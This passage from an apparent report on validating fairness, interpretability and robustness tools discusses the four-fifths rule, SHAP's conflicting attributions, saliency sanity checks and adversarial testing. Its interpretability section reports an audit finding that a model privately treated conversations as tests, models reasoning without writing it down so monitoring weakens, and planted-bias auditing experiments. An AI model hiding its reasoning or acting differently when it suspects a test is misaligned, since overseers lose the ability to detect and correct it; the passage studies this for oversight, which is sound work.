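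That last change can reverse a result. If a model selects 30% of the majority and 45% of a minority, the original rule gives 30/45, or 0.67, and flags the model. The software definition gives 45/30, or 1.5, and does not flag it. Some toolkits avoid this by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, which works when there are two groups.

In February 2022, six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested an 80% threshold. One was a mortgage-monitoring product, and another, AI Fairness 360, used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, also applied it to other metrics, including false positive rates, which the 1978 rule does not cover. The documentation for a fourth, Audit-AI, described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", which the EEOC's own explanation contradicts. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested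 no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and, not finding it, had taken 80% from AI Fairness 360. The toolkits' documentation may have changed since.

The rule has also spread beyond the United States. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, mentions Aequitas in its method for assessing fairness. Kaye and Dixon (2023) call uses like these "off-label" in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum. The term comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes have good reason to prescribe a drug for a condition that the regulator did not approve it for. Similarly, a ratio of selection rates may be informative about mortgages in Singapore, but someone would have to show that it is, and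 the threshold of 0.8 has no special standing there.

### The case for a coarse screen

Someone could accept all of this and still want to keep the four-fifths rule. The EEOC itself argued that significance tests often miss large, real differences when samples are small, and the figures above support that. With 50 applicants in each group and true rates of 30% and 21%, a conventional significance test would detect the disparity in only about 18% of samples, while the four-fifths rule would flag the disadvantaged group in about 65%. The rule also raises many more false alarms, but that may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look.

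Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose results were flagged had to find out which hiring step caused the gap and show that this step was relevant to the job. Where numbers were small, the agencies could consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. The agencies described the ratio as "a numerical basis for drawing an initial inference" and for requiring more information.

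So the defence is persuasive for a regulator or an employer that investigates, but not for a tool that gives a pass or fail. Users of Aequitas were told that if the disparity was within the limits, "this audit will pass". Such a pass ends the inquiry, and with 50 applicants per group, 30% of cases with a true ratio of 0.7 would pass. People may also aim for the threshold itself. Watkins and colleagues worry that users will treat debiasing as a matter of altering the data until the ratio is acceptable. The Office of Legal Counsel, which has very different sympathies, objects that liability for disparate impact pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid it. Once people adjust outcomes to satisfy the metric, a good ratio is much weaker evidence that the underlying process is fair.

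### Whether methods for reducing bias work

The best-documented large comparison is now several years old. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, based on 12 algorithms, three of which were used in more than one setting. Ten of the algorithms came from AI Fairness 360. They applied the methods to eight prediction tasks from five datasets and measured the results with four fairness metrics and 11 metrics of predictive performance, such as accuracy.

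The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios. They significantly reduced performance in 53%, and in 25% both fairness and performance got worse. The 46% is an average across fairness metrics, ranging from 24% on the least favourable to 59% on the most favourable. Even the most successful method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios. The results depended on the task, the model, the protected characteristic and the metric, so a claim that an algorithm "reduces bias" is incomplete without all four.

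These figures describe methods available in about 2021, so they can't show how well current ones perform. Two later studies suggest that the difficulty remains. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined how eight methods, including recent ones, affected each group separately. On tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), gains for one group came with corresponding losses for another. An improved metric conceals those losses. A gap between 40% and 25% closes whether the lower rate rises to 40% or the higher one falls to 25%, and a tool that reports only the gap gives the same result in both cases. Where the number of places is fixed, as it usually is in hiring, some loss for the favoured group is unavoidable and may be what fairness requires. In a medical programme that could expand, the same loss may be a needless harm. Readers of a listing need each group's rate before and after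 the method was applied to tell whether any group lost out.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared conventional methods with newer ones that use a large language model to make predictions and try to make them fairer through the prompt's wording and choice of examples. The conventional methods consistently did better on real-world tabular datasets. At least for this kind of data, a technique's newness or popularity is therefore not a safe substitute for test results.

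### Old datasets

Research on bias mitigation is plentiful. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications. But Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets, and the same few datasets recur.

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000, from the 1994 US census |
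| COMPAS | 6,167 | Whether a defendant reoffends |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit |

Ten studies that use these datasets are weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations. Developers can adjust a method until it does well on the datasets, so the published successes may partly reflect that tuning. None of the three datasets concerns hiring, so an employer would have to assume that a result about incomes in 1994 applies to job applications today. Reviewers of medical evidence call this gap between what researchers tested and what the user needs to know "indirectness".

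The recorded answers are also a problem. COMPAS counts arrests as crimes, so a method can equalise a model's errors in predicting arrests while leaving its errors in predicting crimes unequal. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. If those incomes are accurate, a method that makes a model predict high incomes at the same rate for men and women will make it less accurate, and it is not obvious who benefits, because nobody in the dataset receives anything as a result of the prediction. Some of the performance loss that Chen and colleagues measured could come from tasks like this one, where equal prediction rates are an odd goal.

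*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) introduces FairGround, a corpus of datasets intended to make fairness research more robust and reproducible. A wider choice of data would help with tailoring and coverage, but registry operators would still have to check whether any dataset resembles the buyer's case.

### Bias tests for language models

A ratio of selection rates can only be calculated from yes-or-no decisions, but language models mostly produce text. A common bias test gives the model a short, ambiguous sentence, for example about a nurse and an engineer, and counts how often it identifies the nurse as the woman. But an employer might use the model to summarise CVs, and a model that has learned to answer such questions neutrally could still write weaker summaries for women.

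This is a testable question of predictive validity. Researchers could rank a set of models by their scores on the short test, then give each model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. Assessors who cannot see the names would rate the summaries, and the researchers would rank the models again by how much the ratings differ within pairs. If the two rankings agree, the short test is a reasonable proxy for that task. Otherwise, its score should not influence the employer's choice of model. Researchers could also run an experiment along the lines of AuditBench, training some models to favour men in CV summaries and checking whether the short test identifies them. Tests of mitigation on tabular data can't answer this question, because how a model classifies spreadsheet rows reveals little about the tone of its prose.

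### Failure conditions for a fairness listing

The rule can also miss disparities between groups defined by both race and sex. The EEOC told employers to compare men with women, and racial groups with each other, but did not require them to compare combinations such as Black women and white women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a model selects 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, as do Black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1.0, even though Black women are selected at three-fifths the rate of white women.

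A listing for a fairness tool could cover this and the other conditions in a short table.

| Condition | What goes wrong | What the listing should state |
|---|---|---|
| Few people selected | Chance alone triggers or hides a flag | False-alarm and miss rates at several sample sizes and selection rates |
| Nearly everyone selected | The ratio looks good although one group's rejection rate is far higher | Whether the tool also compares rejection rates |
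| Majority used as the comparison group | The tool misses a disadvantage to the majority | Which group's rate is the denominator |
| Overlapping groups | Separate checks on sex and race both pass | Whether the tool checks combinations, and the smallest group it can handle |
| Use outside US hiring | The 0.8 threshold has no established meaning | Where the threshold comes from, and the date of the legal text |
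| Bias reduction judged on one metric | Other metrics, accuracy or one group's outcomes get worse | Each group's results before and after, on several metrics |
| Tests on a few old datasets | Results may not carry over | Name, year and size of each dataset |
| Language-model output | A short-answer score may not predict bias in longer text | The tasks on which someone has checked the score against real output |

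Makers could fill in the first five rows now, using arithmetic and their own documentation. The last three rows need experiments, and the listing should show where nobody has done them.

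## Validating interpretability tools and recording where they fail

The maker of an interpretability tool may claim that it shows what a model used to reach a prediction, or that it helps people predict the model's behaviour or correct its faults. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model used, and they test this by changing the model or its inputs and checking the explanation against the result. Testing whether the tool helps people requires an experiment in which only some participants see the explanations, and all of them then predict the model's decisions on new cases or look for a fault in it.

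An exact account of a model would be useless to a loan officer if it had a million terms, while a rough and partly wrong hint might help an engineer find a bug quickly.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score how much each of a model's inputs, or features, contributed to a single prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. The equation's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the model only near the original input. Suppose a lending model approves everyone who earns at least £40,000 and refuses everyone else. If LIME varies an applicant's income of £30,000 by only a thousand or two, income will seem to have no effect, although it is the reason the model refused the applicant.

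SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost or gain among players. It treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between a prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. The features' credits always add up to that difference. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts salaries, where the credit for age is the amount a person's age adds to their predicted salary relative to the average.

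For a model with *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group of features *S* that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are available. The result is the average change in expected output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

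The difficult part is *v(S)*, because a model can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the software has to fill them in. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular ways to do this: use a fixed reference value (baseline), draw values from the data regardless of the features already present (marginal), or draw values from cases that match those features (conditional). *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) adds a version that follows the causal relations between features, which someone has to know.

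### Two correct answers for one prediction

The choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but its output is just x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal and each averages 0. For the input (1, 1), the model predicts 1, so the explanation has a credit of 1 to divide between them.

| Features available | Expected output, marginal version | Expected output, conditional version |
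|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ is available and x₁ is missing. The marginal version then draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. The conditional version draws it from cases where x₂ is 1, and in all of these x₁ is 1 too. With two features, each weight in the formula is one half:

Marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

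Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a linear model, where the conditional version gives as much credit to an unused feature as to the correlated feature that the model uses.

Now suppose x₁ records whether a job applicant has had an unbroken career, and x₂ records the applicant's sex, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. Every man in the data has an unbroken career and every woman has had a break. An auditor who uses the marginal version sees a credit of zero for sex and may clear the model, although it scores every man above every woman. Kaye and Dixon warn that governance tools can create "a false sense of confidence", as this zero would. An auditor who uses the conditional version sees 0.5 and may accuse the employer of feeding sex into the decision,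 although deleting that column would not change any score. Real correlations are weaker, but the problem remains. If half the applicants are men and half have unbroken careers, a correlation of 0.6 between sex and unbroken careers gives sex a conditional credit of 0.3 and a marginal credit of zero.

The marginal version looks worse if we replace the model with 2x₁ − x₂, which gives every applicant in the data the same score as before because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The conditional credits stay at 0.5 each, but the marginal credits become 2 for career and −1 for sex. They change because the marginal version runs the model on women with unbroken careers, who don't occur in the data and whom the two models score differently. Marginal credits can therefore depend heavily on how a model scores people who don't exist, while conditional credits don't distinguish a model that uses the sex column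 from one that ignores it.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that the same prediction can have many different Shapley values, because researchers define the value function *v* differently. This is true even though mathematicians have proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain desirable properties. They also compare SHAP with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. The two methods can disagree, and it isn't clear in their example which is correct.

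Two methods can therefore disagree even when both are calculated correctly. The marginal version roughly shows whether the model uses the sex column, and the conditional version whether an applicant's sex helps predict the score. Neither shows whether women are selected less often, which the employer can check by comparing selection rates. A user who runs several methods without first deciding on the question can report whichever answer is most convenient.

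### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

For image models, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered for the prediction. People long judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on appearance. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, destroying what it had learned. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a model has learned should change substantially in both cases.

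GradCAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any model. An engineer debugging a classifier with these maps would mostly see outlines from the photograph.

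Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been reset to an untrained state, but the signs of the values (whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction) no longer matched the original map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) stresses this gap between the metrics and how the maps look, and notes that only two of the methods tested fully passed.

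The tests have since proved less decisive than they looked. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. A failed randomisation test is still a good reason for doubt, but a listing that reports one should name the model and dataset. A pass proves less, because a map can change with the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

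### Impossibility results for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can learn from an attribution how a model behaves near a given input. For example, a user might want to know whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some figure to improve their chances, or whether a medical model responds to an irrelevant watermark on an X-ray.

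Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the credits sum to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model merely adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any test that relies only on the output of such a method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

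In the watermark case, the faulty models are those that respond to the watermark. Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.5, which add up to 1, so the method is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would score 1.7.

A model with a single feature shows why. Completeness requires that feature's credit to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If a lending model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, and the average is also 60%, the credit is zero, even if the prediction rises or falls steeply as the feature increases from the applicant's value. One can also change a flexible model far from the applicant to give the credit any value, without changing how the model behaves near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a real example, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero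 to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem applies to models flexible enough to take many shapes, such as ordinary neural networks, and its two figures are for the worst-case model of each kind. SHAP could still do well on the models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved each feature they tested up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded how the model responded, and checked whether the attribution would have led a user to expect the same response.

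SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated a single pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about maps that highlight whole regions. The networks were also small by current standards. Even so, a maker who claims that SHAP answers such questions now has to show that it does for the kind of model concerned.

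*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions that have one group of correlated features. It also proposes crediting groups of features together. In the hiring example, career and sex would jointly receive the credit of 1, without any claim to know how to divide it.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times. If the watermark has ten pixels and the models' outputs can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs per model would detect over 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method suits narrow questions.

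### Sparse autoencoders and simpler baselines

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. Other tools examine its activations, the numbers a language model computes between reading a prompt and producing a word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the original numbers from them. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or an intention. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves", and researchers still have to work out what the items mean.

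One test of faithfulness is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in a series of forum posts titled *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported prediction error on a linear scale, which made the damage look smaller. An increase in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing error by half a point takes much more computing power when the error is already low. In a reply, the researcher Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but thought the conversion to computing power was hard to get right, and added that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". These are informal estimates from two years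 ago, and newer autoencoders may lose less.

A buyer will care more about whether the tool does a job better than a simpler method. To detect harmful requests, for example, one can train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, directly on the model's activations. If the probe works as well as a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder adds nothing to that task, even if its dictionary items are real. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on similar practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Josh Engels and other members of the team, describes a wider change of strategy, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving particular problems and measuring progress empirically.

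### Tools that turn activations into text

Anthropic has tried to make activations readable by translating them into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of the model under study, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward truth. A description could therefore contain a false statement that helps the second copy reconstruct the activations, and a reader would have no way to notice.

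The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some conversations as tests without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods, for instance by varying the prompts. They also ran a planted-behaviour test, as in AuditBench. AI agents with the new tool did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without seeing the misbehaving model's training data.

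This is better evidence than a set of plausible descriptions, but the false-alarm rate on sound models is again unknown. Anthropic also developed the tool it tested, so replication by another group would be valuable.

The need for such tools is growing faster than the evidence for them. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

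According to Lindsey, methods that inspect activations directly, such as translating them into text, can help catch problems that reading a model's output misses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Registries should ask for this kind of disclosure, in which a developer with an interest in the tool's reputation identifies a use that the evidence doesn't support but leaves room for using the tool as an additional check. A registry could copy the statement into its listing and ask for the miss rate and false-alarm rate behind it.

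### The case for imperfect explanations

Engineers who use these tools might reply that faithfulness is too strict a standard. If a saliency map highlights the watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can blank out the watermark, run the model again and see whether the diagnosis changes. The engineer needs the map only to decide what to test, and a false lead wastes a few minutes. Testing every possible feature would take far longer.

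I think this is a good defence of debugging, provided someone checks. It doesn't apply to clearing a model, because an engineer who sees nothing suspicious on the map has no lead to follow and may stop looking. Nor does it help a loan applicant who is told that higher savings would improve her chances. She can't rerun the bank's model, and might save for a year to no effect. Work cited by Adebayo and colleagues shows that people can deliberately make some explanations misleading, so an auditor shouldn't rely on explanations prepared by the company under audit.

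A claim that a tool helps with debugging also needs its own evidence. Users can misread an explanation, as in the user evaluation that Berman and colleagues reviewed, and false leads can do more harm than good, as in AuditBench. The tool's maker could give engineers models with planted faults, let half of the engineers use the tool, and compare how many faults each group finds and how long they take.

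### Failure conditions for an interpretability listing

A listing should say whether the maker claims the tool is faithful, useful to people, or both, and for which models and tasks. It should also cover any of the following conditions that apply.

- When features are correlated, credit depends on how the software fills in missing ones. The listing should name the default method and warn that a credit of zero for a protected attribute doesn't show that the model treats groups alike.
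- A credit near zero can hide a strong effect, and a positive credit doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. If the maker recommends the tool for advising applicants, the listing should report how often such advice was right when someone reran the model.
- Local methods such as LIME can miss effects that appear only after a large change. The listing should state how far the software varies each input.
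- Saliency maps can look convincing even when they have little to do with the model. The listing should give the results of both randomisation tests, with the model and dataset.
- Sparse autoencoders lose information. The listing should report how much worse the model performs on the reconstructed activations, and how a simpler method did on the same task.
- Text descriptions of activations can be fluent and false. The listing should report how often independent checks confirmed them, how often the tool raised an alarm about a sound model, and whether the developer advises against using it as the main safeguard.

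## Validating robustness tools and recording where they fail

A model that reads road signs may fail because snow covers a sign, or because someone has put stickers on it to fool the model. Robustness to natural changes means that a model keeps working when the data in use differ from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Adversarial robustness means that it keeps working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A tool that tests one kind of robustness may reveal little about the other. The OECD's listing for ART names four threats, all deliberate. A hospital would need a different tool to check whether its model will cope with a new scanner, although the listing's mention of support for "all data types" might reasonably lead it to expect that ART would show this.

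### What a clean result is worth

If a tester slightly alters a photograph of a stop sign and the model reads it as a speed limit sign, the tester has found a failure that anyone can confirm by running the model on the same image. If the tester finds no such image, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noting that one working attack shows a defence can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

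A result of "no failures found" is informative only if the tool is known to have high enough sensitivity, meaning that it finds failures when they are present. Suppose half of all models have some weakness. If a tool finds the weakness in 90% of the models that have it, a model that passes still has a 9% chance of having it. If the tool finds it in only 20% of them, the chance is 44%, barely below the 50% chance before the test.

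The number of tests matters too. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. (R-BED's bound of 6.0% for 60 clean attempts is slightly higher than 3/60 because it corresponds to 97.5% confidence.)

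The bound holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. A bound based on three hundred summer photographs does not apply to the failure rate in snow. Random tests also do not limit what an attacker can do. If one in a million small alterations to a sign fools the model, a test of three hundred random alterations would almost certainly find none that do, and the 1% bound would be correct. But an attacker who can search systematically needs to find only one.

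### How published defences fared under stronger tests

To test an image classifier's robustness, researchers usually take images that it classifies correctly and use a program to search for small changes that cause errors. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly. A better search can only find more failures, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

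Most of these programs use the model's gradients to decide how to change each pixel. Some defences make the gradients useless to the program without removing the failures. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on this effect. Using tests adapted to each defence, and within the original papers' limits on the attacker, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack was 9% or less for six of the seven.

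Adapting a test takes skill, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 models without a random component, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One model with a published figure of 64% scored zero. Another had an accuracy of 89% under one of the four attacks and zero under a different one, so a tester who ran only the first would have been misled.

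Most of the published figures were too high by 10 points or less, so they still have some value. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because several researchers did not reply or could not supply their models.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, and a later case supports this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), AutoAttack succeeded against the defence 52% of the time on a standard set of images, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

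The problem extends beyond misclassified images to privacy defences, which are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that tests of these defences had substantially underestimated how much the models leak. Testers had again used fixed attacks against defences that changed the gradients. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warn that research on the robustness of language models could develop the same problem.

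### Checking the testing software

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested robustness-testing software in *AttackBench*, comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowing each the same number of passes through the model. Their "optimality" score measures how close an implementation comes to the smallest input changes with which any of the 102 succeeded. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the same attack scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART.

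Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting that made ART restart the search five times instead of once, so it used up its computing allowance before trying smaller changes. Someone with more computing time might therefore do better with ART, and its developers may have changed the default since. The original code isn't always best either. In one comparison on larger photographs, it scored 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library. Still, a company that ran ART with its default settings could have obtained a reassuring result mainly because the search was weak, and neither of the OECD's two listings for ART contained a warning about this.

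Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, note that public libraries often include rewritten attacks that were not checked against the original code. Some of the resulting errors crash the software, which at least alerts the user. Errors that let an attack run normally but find too little are worse, because the user gets no warning.

Simple checks can reveal a broken test. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit should succeed every time, so a lower success rate means that the search for a successful change is faulty. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs. A test that shows none of them can still be unsound, according to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, although other researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof of a sound test. A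 registry that adopts such a checklist should use it to reject bad tests, not to approve the rest.

### The standard benchmark in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 models on it. The main track has 98, and the newest dates from 2024. The best of them classifies 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Its robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of these right, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on them. Bunzel found that papers rarely report this loss of accuracy, which a buyer of a tool for hardening models would want to know about.

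AutoAttack has held up fairly well. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with new combinations of attacks on 13 models set aside for the comparison. The new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the models, but its optimality was at least 98% on all 13 under the kind of limit used in RobustBench's main track. The rankings are less stable. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size of the permitted change, under a limit on the total change to the image, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by five places or more.

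Models might also score lower on new test images. Many leading models train on synthetic images, and *Rethinking RobustBench* found that these resemble the test images more closely than the original training images do. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could produce comparable robustness.

The phrase "tested with AutoAttack" can describe different tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of the four attacks and cut the number of search steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time. Its scores were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. The difference is small and the paper discloses it, but a registry listing that gave only the test's name would not show it.

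A test that finds no failures becomes weaker evidence of robustness as attacks improve, whereas a failure found in version 1.0 of a model remains proof about that version. RobustBench invites outsiders to contribute better attacks, according to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms. An older copy of RobustBench's results table, in Carlini's *Initial Query*, has columns for accuracy under AutoAttack, "best known robust accuracy" and a flag for potentially unreliable results. Registries could include the same three columns.

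### Mathematical certificates

A certificate avoids the ageing problem, because it proves that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. One widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to an image many times, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. Noisy copies of a slightly altered image largely overlap with noisy copies of the original, so if the vote is lopsided enough, a small alteration can't overturn it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the size of the safe region:

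R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since p₂ can't exceed 1 − p₁, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁), as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. If σ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

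The exact value of p₁ is unknown, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, as described in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021). If 90 of 100 noisy copies agree, the 95% lower bound is about 0.84 and the radius shrinks to about 0.49. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the true p₁ could be below the bound.

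A radius of 0.64 is hard to interpret without knowing how the method measures distance. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255 before leaving the certified region. The main track of RobustBench, the best-known benchmark, allows changes of up to 8, so a model with this certificate could still fail against attacks within the benchmark's standard limit.

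*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes other limits of certificates. A certified answer may be wrong, since a model that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for every image. The image may also have been altered before it reached the model, in which case the model can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. Certificates usually don't cover rotating or shifting an image, corrupting the training data or stealing the model.

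Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee may improve security but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. Their concern is a good reason to print a certificate's omissions next to its radius, but a weaker reason to avoid certificates altogether. Within their limits, certificates are stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks.

### Natural changes and language models

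For many buyers, ordinary variation, such as a change in the mix of cases, is a greater risk than attackers. Suppose a language model answers 90% of contract questions and 50% of tax questions correctly. It would score 82% on a benchmark with 80% contract questions and 20% tax questions, but 58% at a firm where those proportions are reversed. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a measure, Harmony, of how evenly a model's performance is spread across a benchmark's subject areas. Harmony differed widely across the 19 language-model benchmarks studied, and where it was low, the overall score was more likely to overstate broad competence. A registry could ask for Harmony alongside any average score, though it doesn't measure performance on subjects the benchmark leaves out.

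Little is known about whether robustness scores for language models predict how the models behave in use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) addresses a similar question for AI agents. On a planning task with 20 teams, the rankings on public and private tests were correlated, but the average private score was 11.3 points lower. The public scores were therefore some help in choosing between agents but a poor guide to how well the chosen agent would do. They were also coarse, with only eight different values among the 20 teams. Private tests do not measure behaviour in use either, so a proper answer would require following deployed models and comparing their failures with their earlier scores.

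Small changes in wording are easier to study. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers paraphrased benchmark questions and checked whether the models' scores and ranking changed. The results of such tests may not apply beyond the setting tested. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), researchers measured robustness on Java programming problems. They caution that the scores may not carry over to other programming languages, although they expect their method to.

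### What a robustness listing should state

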